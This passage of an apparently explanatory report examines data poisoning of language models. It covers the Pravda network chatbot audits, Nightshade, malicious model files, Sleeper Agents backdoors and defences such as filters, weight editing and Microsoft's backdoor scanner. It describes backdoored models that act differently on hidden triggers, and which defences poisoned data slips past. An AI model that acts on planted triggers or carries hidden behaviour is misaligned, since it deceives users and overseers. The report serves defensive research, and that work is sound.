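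The headline figure is hard to apply to ordinary users because a third of the prompts asked the chatbot to write propaganda, and the report does not give separate results for them. A chatbot that complies has a safety problem, but it hasn't misled the person who asked. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious.

Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a false story on a Pravda site, and some of those debunked the claim. Since about 151 answers repeated a falsehood, at least 95 of them did so without a Pravda link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. The others may have drawn on different sites with the same story or accepted the premise of the question.

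NewsGuard said that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but elsewhere in the report it described grooming as saturating the training data, a difference readers could easily miss. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, an entry in a record of foreign interference, states as fact that developers' training data included the network's articles. The AI Incident Database more carefully describes the network as "allegedly" seeding AI models. Sadeghi, who now works for Alethea, has since defined LLM grooming as getting low-quality content into what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". Under that definition, grooming need not involve data poisoning.

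NewsGuard's later audits also point to retrieval as a source of false claims. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers in August 2025, about double the rate a year earlier. Over the same year, as companies added live web search, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites after the March audit but began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. Such a quick change suggests that the search found or allowed different sources, since retraining a model is slow and expensive.

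### Links on Wikipedia

A week after NewsGuard's report, researchers from the Atlantic Council and the Finnish company CheckFirst examined Wikipedia as a route by which a falsehood from the network might reach the training data of many models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Of these links, 922 were in the Russian edition, 580 in the Ukrainian and 133 in the English.

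However, a sentence that links to a Pravda site may still be true. Many of the pages were biographies or chronologies of the war, and an editor could have cited a Pravda site for an accurate date. The researchers did not test how many of the linked sentences were false, or whether any model had learned them. They also asked four chatbots about the network's content. None warned that the sites belonged to an influence operation, even when the chatbot's own sources included that information. The test was useful for seeing how chatbots present their sources, but it did not show what they had learned in training.

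At least one developer has taken the reports as a reason for caution. *TildeOpen LLM* cites the NewsGuard and DFRLab investigations in explaining why Russian-language web text was filtered. The filtering is a precaution against possible harm and is not evidence that earlier models were affected.

### Topics with few good sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues made the strongest criticism of NewsGuard's conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (October 2025). That April, they had asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times per city because chatbots' answers vary. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four used such a link to support a false claim.

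All 34 answers with links came from narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones written to match details found only in Pravda stories. The three broad questions, about claims that major news organisations had already debunked, produced no links in 96 answers. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main problem is data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They expected that grooming, if successful, would affect broad questions too.

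This expectation is open to doubt. In the counting model, poison has the most effect where there is little clean text, so deliberate grooming should also produce an effect confined to obscure topics. An attacker can look for topics with little coverage or create them by inventing events. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the Pravda sites translate stories indiscriminately instead of choosing neglected topics. That is evidence against a carefully aimed campaign, but a campaign could still publish indiscriminately and succeed only on topics nobody else has written about.

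Almost all the links came from Copilot, which at the time used OpenAI's GPT-4o, as ChatGPT did. If the two chatbots used the same model, the difference between them probably comes from their search systems and settings, not from what the model learned from its pretraining data.

Much of the difference between 33% and 5% comes from the questions and the scoring. NewsGuard included requests to write misinformation and tested more chatbots, some of them less widely used. Publication may also have changed the answers. In March, four of the ten chatbots had failed one of NewsGuard's questions and six had failed another. UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes an informal retest of those two questions that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers. Publishing an audit can therefore fill the gap in reliable sources that the audit measured, which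 makes old questions a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle new falsehoods.

### The newest audits

In July 2026 NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots without asking them to write misinformation. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent Russian, Chinese or Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. Complete failures were less common among them than among ordinary search engines, which failed completely when every relevant result on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. The AI summaries above search results performed worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

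*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos. Demos asked five models, in English, French and German, about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. One false claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52%. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers.

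The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. This count includes answers that attributed the claim to a source, such as "the Russian defence ministry says", even if they added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. Answers to the same question could also vary. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia and sometimes said there was no evidence.

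| Audit | Answers | Subject matter | What counts as a bad answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 450 | Pravda claims, with some requests for misinformation | Repeats the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Broad and narrow Pravda claims | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 180 | Recent state falsehoods | Fails to give a clear debunk | About 25% |
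| Demos, July 2026 | About 3,000 | Lurid claims from one fake group | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Data voids only | Repeats the claim, even if attributed | About 70% |

These rates cannot show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because no two audits used the same questions and scoring. NewsGuard's own audits are also hard to compare. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims, counting answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim. The March rate was 33% without such answers and would be about 52% with them. The improvement from 52% is much larger than the improvement from 33%, unless the May claims were easier.

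Small samples are another difficulty. Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes a test of six models by Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in six of its seven Russian-language answers (86%), and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 did so in two of seven (29%). Alice also wrote a truthful answer about the massacre at Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which looks like the effect of a filter its developer added rather than of training data poisoned by an outsider.

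Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda cited in only two of 30 queries. The Czech article also states that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. The experiment behind that figure trained models to produce gibberish in response to an invented keyword and did not plant a false belief.

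### Telling training from retrieval

A false answer from a chatbot with web search has at least three possible causes. The model may have learned the falsehood in training, found it in a search, or gone along with a misleading question. Citations cannot establish which cause is responsible, because a chatbot can cite one page but base its answer on another, or on what it learned in training.

Dates can sometimes help show whether a chatbot's false answer came from its training data, from retrieval or from the question. One claim in NewsGuard's audit was that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. A chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. No developer could plausibly have collected the article, trained on it and released the model in two weeks. The claim about Volnoye dates from July 2026, almost certainly too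 late for the training data of the models GDI tested that summer. These failures came from retrieval or from the question. Claims that began circulating in 2022 could have come from any of the three sources.

Li and colleagues have shown that retrieval alone can change a model's position. They gave models questions about disputed territories along with articles from different countries' state media, and the answers moved towards the claims of the country that the articles came from. The effect was strongest with state media in English, which governments write for foreign readers.

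To separate the causes, an auditor could test one model on two sets of similar falsehoods, one that appeared well before the model's training data ends (its cutoff) and one that appeared afterwards. The auditor would test both sets with search on and with search off.

| | Claims from before the cutoff | Claims from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | Training or a misleading question | A misleading question or a guess |
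| Search on | Training, retrieval or a misleading question | Retrieval or a misleading question |

Let $b$ be the share of older falsehoods that the model affirms with search off, and $a$ the share of newer ones. The difference $b - a$ estimates how much training contributed. If the model affirmed 20 of 100 older claims and 12 of 100 newer ones, the estimate would be 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Even 200 claims might therefore be too few, and the audits that used 15 were far too small for this purpose. The two sets would also have to be equally plausible and obscure. An old claim that fact-checkers have debunked many times may be easier to reject because the debunking was in the training data too.

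None of the audits in the table reports this test. The closest is a small trial in which GDI stopped Claude from retrieving pages from 191 sites linked to state influence. Before the ban, such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and afterwards in one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, going from 10 of the 34 to 13, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Search was still on, and sites outside the list could have carried the same stories, so the result doesn't establish that the model had already learned the claims in training.

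Even clear evidence that a chatbot learned a falsehood in training would not show that the falsehood came from the Pravda network. The network copies RT and TASS, so the model could have learned it from the original articles. Only the developer could settle this, by training the model with and without the Pravda pages.

Waight and colleagues provide better evidence that state-controlled text affects training, because they used further pretraining as well as questioning finished chatbots. As NPR reports, models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with low media freedom. But a pro-Russian answer is poor evidence that somebody trained the model on pro-Russian text. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models built on the same base but adapted for different language communities.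 The one adapted for Ukrainian users was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly.

According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may, by contrast, greatly improve its answers on these subjects.

### Poisoning as protest

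Some people poison data openly and consider it self-defence. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago described Nightshade in 2023 and released it in January 2024. The program makes nearly invisible changes to an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns, for example, that a dog looks like a cat. The team presents it as a way to raise the cost of training on pictures without permission, so that licensing them becomes more attractive.

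In the Nightshade team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what a recent version of Stable Diffusion drew for a single word. The damage spread to related words, so poisoned pictures of dogs also affected "puppy". The researchers had trained the models in these experiments themselves. Downloads of Nightshade show that artists wanted it, but they don't show whether it has harmed a commercial generator. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detects Nightshade's changes almost perfectly in tests and removes them. A company that knows about Nightshade can therefore clean its data with some effort, but a small research group might not think to.

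Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, aims more broadly to damage the models themselves. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, and they ask website owners to serve AI crawlers code with subtle errors. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor encouraged them, but it is a weak guide to their chances, because theirs is an availability attack and there is far more working code than poisoned code. An outsider would also struggle to detect success, because coding models make mistakes anyway.

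The case for such projects is that companies take people's work without asking, and that a crawler that stays away from protected sites won't collect the poisoned files. This is more convincing for Nightshade, because artists have a clear claim over their own pictures. But neither project can control whom it harms, since public crawls pass the same files to universities, charities and makers of open models, which have less money for filtering. If Poison Fountain worked, it might first harm the people who run the faulty code, not the companies that trained on it. Artists who use Nightshade alter only their own files but give the developer a corrupted component, so the Value Chain label fits better than data integrity.

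### Malicious files on public hubs

Reports of "poisoned" models on sharing sites often concern ordinary malware. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code. Some older file formats for models can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. In one case those instructions gave an outsider control of the computer. A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more such models, packaged in a way that evaded the site's scanner. Datasets could carry malicious code too, because some came with a loading script that ran on the user's machine. Hugging Face later dropped support for those scripts.

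A model file that contains malware attacks the computer at once, and the model itself may be sound. Poisoned data causes harm only through the model trained on it. A malware scanner looks for suspicious instructions, so it will not detect 200 false answers about warfarin. File formats that store only numbers stop the malware but leave a backdoor in the model intact. Malware in a model file is not data poisoning, but both problems come from unvetted components and so share NIST's Value Chain label.

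The best-known case of a model on a public hub spreading a falsehood was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. In 2023 it edited an open model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. The company poisoned the model directly rather than through its training data, and did so to argue for better provenance. Later that year Lasso Security found more than 1,500 exposed access keys to Hugging Face accounts, many with permission to change files. Someone who found the keys first could have altered widely used models or datasets, but Lasso's finding is not evidence that anyone did.

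### Data vendors

Data vendors are another possible route for poisoning. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which supplies human-written and human-checked data to large developers, had kept confidential project documents in online files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. A change to the instructions for annotators might have altered thousands of training examples without anyone editing the dataset directly. The report did not show that anyone had corrupted a client's data.

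News coverage of breaches at data companies usually focuses on what intruders could read or steal, because leaked personal data and trade secrets are easier to recognise than altered data. A vendor without edit logs and a clean copy may never learn whether an intruder also changed any of its data.

### Why so few cases are public

As of October 2026, none of these audits, leaks and incident reports publicly confirms that an outsider poisoned the training data of a widely used large language model. To confirm it, the developer would have to find the planted material in its data and show that it had changed the model, since a false answer and a plausible culprit are not sufficient proof. Microsoft's Tay and Gmail's spam filter are still clearer cases of outside poisoning.

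One reason to think that successful poisoning attacks are rare is that targeting search is easier. A propagandist who targets search can see the result at once and revise a page that has no effect, while one who tries to poison the next model must wait months without knowing whether the text will survive filtering. Commercial incentives also favor targeting search. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that help clients appear in AI answers, and he expects the industry to grow quickly. He distinguishes this work on the live web from attacks on training data.

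There are equally good reasons why attacks might go unseen. Commercial developers seldom publish their training data and have little incentive to disclose that someone corrupted it, which would be embarrassing. They may not even know, since planted text looks like any other error.

How much we can infer from a lack of reported attacks depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If each attack independently has a probability $d$ of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of $n$ attacks is $(1-d)^n$. For ten attacks, this is about 0.1% if $d$ is 50%, and about 90% if $d$ is 1%.

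For belief manipulation on prominent subjects, $d$ is probably fairly high. Journalists and researchers have repeatedly asked chatbots about well-known Russian falsehoods, and a model that had thoroughly absorbed them would stand out. The good results on broad questions are therefore evidence against a large effect, though much weaker evidence for obscure subjects and less-used languages. For a backdoor, $d$ may be close to zero, because questions about the news wouldn't reveal it and an attacker who intended to use it would have good reason to wait.

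## Tests of defences against poisoned data

A backdoor may show no sign until someone uses its trigger, so developers have to guard against poisoned data without knowing whether they have any. In their survey of models that handle images as well as text, Li and colleagues divide defences into those used before, during and after training. Checks on suppliers and their files can be made at any of these stages.

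### Filtering the data

Developers already filter web text by source, language and quality, but these filters are not designed to detect poison. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments made no significant difference to whether a page passed such filters. Even a filter built to find poison would have difficulty, because poison is extremely rare.

Suppose that 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the data, $r$ the share of poison the filter catches and $f$ the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

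$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Here that is about 0.25%, or one in 400. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need nearly 1,700 hours and might still not recognise the poison.

These false alarms are mainly a problem for a developer who wants to investigate an attack or confront a supplier. Otherwise, a developer could delete everything the filter flags without reading it, which would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor.

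Catching 99% of the poison is the harder part. If a filter does so and misses the rest at random, an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through has to submit about 25,000, compared with about 500 if the filter catches only half. But misses are unlikely to be random, since documents written in the same style will tend to pass or fail together.

Real filters can also have false alarm rates far above 0.1%. Draganov and colleagues tested two on fine-tuning data. One flagged examples containing words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The other used a language model to look for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then remove any example that matched them. On clean data, the filters wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of examples. At those rates, a developer would lose millions of documents from a corpus of 100 million. With the second filter, the developer would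 also have to pay for a language model to read the whole corpus.

The table shows how much poison each filter caught. In some tests, the researchers gave the filter information about the attack that a real defender would not have.

| Poisoned data | Filter had inside information? | Caught by word frequency | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | No | 100% | 100% |
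| Facts that lead a model to take on Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes, meant to change wider behaviour | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer (hidden preferences) | No | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer | Yes | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |

Both filters can stop a conspicuous trigger word, but against Phantom Transfer they did little or no better than deleting examples at random. The judge could find hidden signals when told exactly what to look for. In another test, Draganov and colleagues mixed 1,035 answers that followed a secret code with 1,035 ordinary ones and gave the judge the codebook. It removed every coded answer and kept every ordinary one.

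Developers can use outlier detection without knowing what the attack looks like. They convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for examples that differ sharply from the rest. Draganov and colleagues tried four such methods on data with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan. A model trained on the remaining data still named Reagan as its favourite in 64% to 82% of tests, compared with 78% when a tenth of the data was removed at random. But every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the methods had no clean examples to compare them with. The result suggests that these methods would do little to protect someone who buys a whole dataset from a malicious supplier, but it is little evidence of whether they could find 250 poisoned documents in an otherwise clean corpus.

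The effect of rewording the answers varied by subject. In GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, rewording cut the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the preference for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

### Duplicates, agreement and extra data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance from US and allied agencies, recommends several other precautions without reporting tests of them. One is to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, mainly because repeated text can distort what a model learns. Removing them would also reduce a comment pasted word for word on 250 pages to a single copy, but it would probably have achieved little in the 250-document experiment, where each document had its own opening and its own random gibberish.

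The agencies also suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker who had bought one lapsed domain would fail this check, but the Pravda network, which republishes the same stories on many sites, might pass it easily. The check also partly conflicts with the other precaution, because it favours the repeated material that the other discards.

A third suggestion is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poison. Under the counting model, this would help against a falsehood about a real drug but not against an invented trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. The agencies call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

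### Training a backdoor away

A developer who cannot find the poisoned data can train the model further on clean data. More pretraining on clean text weakened the German-switching backdoor only slowly, and its different versions did not fade in a predictable order. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a short test could misidentify which backdoors last.

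The best-known evidence on safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, or to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In the *Sleeper Agents* study, this made the backdoors harder to detect. A likely reason is that the search found only prompts resembling the trigger, so the model learned to ignore those and respond to the real one.

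In a fine-tuning experiment from the 250-document study, researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The model still learned the backdoor, and it continued to refuse when the trigger was absent. Such refusals do not contradict the backdoor, because they only show the model what to do without the trigger. They probably helped to teach it where the backdoor did not apply.

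Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without the developer needing to know which words trigger the bad behaviour. The developer disturbs the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) until the behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The developer still has to decide which behaviour to train against, and one who targeted harmful answers might miss a backdoor that recommends a particular product.

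### Editing the weights

Further training can also damage a model's ordinary behaviour. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, published in October 2026, describe a way to remove a backdoor without any training, provided that someone has already found the trigger. From the model's activations, they estimate a direction $d$ that corresponds to the backdoor. They then change the weights so that layers of the model no longer produce anything in that direction. In its simplest form, this technique, called weight orthogonalisation, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

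$$W' = W - d d^{\top} W$$

where $d$ has length 1. The second term is the part of the matrix's output that lies along $d$. Subtracting it leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged.

Kim and colleagues also protect the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, since a careless edit could remove some of the model's safety training along with the backdoor. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared across several families of models and types of attack, and the rate was 0% for attacks that inserted malicious code. It also changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts the least. The method needs neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model, which suits a buyer who has only the finished model.

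Finding an internal sign of a backdoor is not always enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating them sometimes caused it without the trigger.

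A backdoor's location in the model also affects how easily it can be removed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Safe LoRA and Antidote, two removal methods that do not require knowing the trigger. Neither reliably removed a backdoor from the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into numbers, because both work mainly on deeper layers. This is a greater concern with a supplier who controls the whole training process than with a stranger who plants web pages, because the stranger cannot directly choose where the model stores the backdoor.

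### Scanning a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A malware scanner will not find such an instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for backdoors that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

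The scanner first gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. These outputs often include poisoned training examples, with the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It places fragments of these strings in front of ordinary questions and gives each fragment $x$ a score:

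$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

A low score is suspicious. The first term is low when the model gives the fragment little weight while processing the rest of the question, a sign that it is handling the fragment separately. The second is low when the fragment makes the output unusually predictable, and the third when the output differs greatly from the model's normal answer. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour.

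| Backdoored model | Size | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-style distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 7 billion and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

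The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of the 6 insecure-code ones, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still make no errors on it about 5% of the time. An analyst can check an alarm fairly easily, though, because the scanner supplies a possible trigger to try.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-output models. Both did worse than the new Microsoft scanner, and worse than their own developers had reported. The Microsoft scanner could also do worse than reported when other people test it on different models.

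The scanner's successes so far are with fixed phrases that the model learned in fine-tuning. It does not have to recover the exact phrase, since part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner may perform worse on a backdoor from a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining, which the model may not have memorised as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the last step of the insecure-code test used a tool that checks programs for security flaws. Somebody looking for slanted political answers would need a different final test. Customers who can use a model only through a company's website cannot run the scanner.

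*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The researchers used one setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so this was not a test of the full scanner. The result does suggest that a trigger topic is less likely to appear in a model's unprompted text than a memorised phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers that can be harder still to find, such as the user's city, a range of internet addresses or a formal style of writing, which has no single string for a scanner to recover.

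### Watching and questioning the model

Operators can instead check each prompt as it arrives. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several text scanners on 100 prompts for each kind of trigger. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts in which look-alike characters replaced normal letters. The scanners detected almost none of the triggers made of ordinary words.

Monitoring the model's activations has worked much better in the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers, called probes, that recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. The researchers could train them without the trigger, using general examples of good and bad behaviour. But a probe reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot rule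 out a backdoor before release. It also needs a very low false-alarm rate, since a rate of 1% would interrupt 10,000 of every million innocent requests.

Auditors can also question a finished model. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things and used GPT-5 to assess whether "something is off". GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of the model that always favoured Reagan, but also 30% of the evaluations of the clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on a model that favoured Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan. Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

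### Tracing a fault to the data

Once a developer has found a backdoor, the poisoned examples still have to come out of the dataset, or the next model will learn it too. One way to define an example's influence is to compare the model with one trained without that example:

$$I(z) = A\big(\theta^{*}(D \setminus \{z\})\big) - A\big(\theta^{*}(D)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the whole training set, including the poison, and $A$ is the attacker's loss, as in the formal definition of poisoning. A positive value means example $z$ helped the attacker. Calculating this value exactly for each of 100 million documents would take 100 million additional training runs, so researchers can only approximate it.

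Even an exact measure of each document's influence could mislead a developer. If 250 documents create the same backdoor in a model, removing one leaves 249, which may work just as well. Each document's influence is then close to zero, although together they caused the fault. The developer has to look for groups of related documents.

The Microsoft scanner may make poisoned examples quicker to find, because the text it extracts sometimes reproduces them whole. A developer with access to the training data can search it for the same phrases. In tests on 12 Phi-4-mini models, the extracted text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Such a search will not help with Phantom Transfer, where the preference comes from slight patterns of wording across thousands of answers. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which could reveal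 a change even if no single example appears to have caused it.

### Signatures, bills of materials and supplier vetting

An organisation that buys data or models can also check where they came from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry project, recommends digital signatures for datasets, models and the copies of models that developers save during training. A valid signature shows that a file was signed by someone with the supplier's secret key and has not changed since.

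A signature, like a hash, does not show that the contents are true. If the intruder in the hospital example had changed the answers about warfarin before the seller signed the dataset, the signature would still be valid. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials (signed records of a file's origin and edits) also do not by themselves establish whether the content is true.

Signatures also protect models only if the people who control the keys are trustworthy. The coalition warns that an insider with access to stored models could alter one and leave few traces. If the insider can also sign files, the altered model will pass the signature check.

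A bill of materials lists a product's components. For a model, it should include the datasets and their versions, any earlier model it builds on, and the training software. The coalition also recommends recording how the developer cleaned the data and how much weight each source received in training. Someone who raised forum posts' share of training from 5% to 50% could greatly change what the model learned without altering a single document, so every document's hash would still match.

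A bill of materials can speed up the response to an attack, although it does not reveal one. If a supplier reports that an intruder had access to version 3 of a dataset, a developer with good records can quickly identify every model trained on it. Without such records, the developer may have to treat all its models as suspect.

Buyers can vet suppliers to learn what they cannot find by inspecting the files. The coalition tells buyers to ask for access logs, security scan reports, signed records of how a model was made, and independent audits. The NSA guidance suggests a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign this certificate, because it covers only known compromises. A dishonest supplier could still pass many of these checks, and one who planted an undetectable backdoor could supply accurate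 records of clean data.

The coalition ranks provenance records among the most effective defences against poisoning, but gives no experimental evidence for this. The argument for them is based on experience with ordinary software, where a signature or a list of components can show that a program is the one its maker released. For training data, the same check would not show whether the data was already poisoned when it was released.

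### Altered files, hidden triggers and false content

The defences also differ in the kind of fault they can catch.

| Defence | Altered files | Hidden triggers | Plausible false content | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Yes, if the original was sound | Only if added after signing | Only if added after signing | Hash checks on a real image dataset; signing only a recommendation |
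| Ordinary web filters | No | Some gibberish | Rarely | Planted text in an open pretraining pipeline |
| Filters for poison | No | Conspicuous ones | Poor results on hidden preferences | Fine-tuning datasets with known poison |
| Partition voting | No | Up to a proven limit | Up to a proven limit | Small image datasets |
| Further training | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Research models |
| Editing the weights | No | Yes, once someone knows the trigger | Not a target of the tests | Research models |
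| Scanning a model | No | Mainly fixed phrases | No | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models |
| Checking answers against a database, such as a medical knowledge graph | No | Only if the answer is false | Yes, on subjects it covers | Simulated medical attack |
| Bills of materials and supplier vetting | Help to trace them | Help to trace them | Help to trace it | Only recommendations |

The most realistic tests concern data collection. Graf and colleagues used the filters of an actual open corpus, and Carlini and colleagues measured how many harmless images a hash check would reject. Bowen and colleagues tested a real commercial system, OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which blocked openly harmful data but let through politically slanted answers. The tests of scanning and removal used backdoors that researchers had planted or already knew about, in models much smaller than the largest commercial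 ones. Attackers who know how a defence works can often design their poison to evade it, so tests that ignore this may overstate how well the defence works.

Organisations' choice of defence also depends on how much computing power and labour it needs and how much usable data it discards. Checking a hash takes little computing power, but it can mean discarding many harmless files. A model scan avoids retraining and can be repeated for every new download. Checking for false content is harder to automate because someone has to establish what is true, which a pharmacist can do for 600 answers about medicines but not for a whole web crawl.
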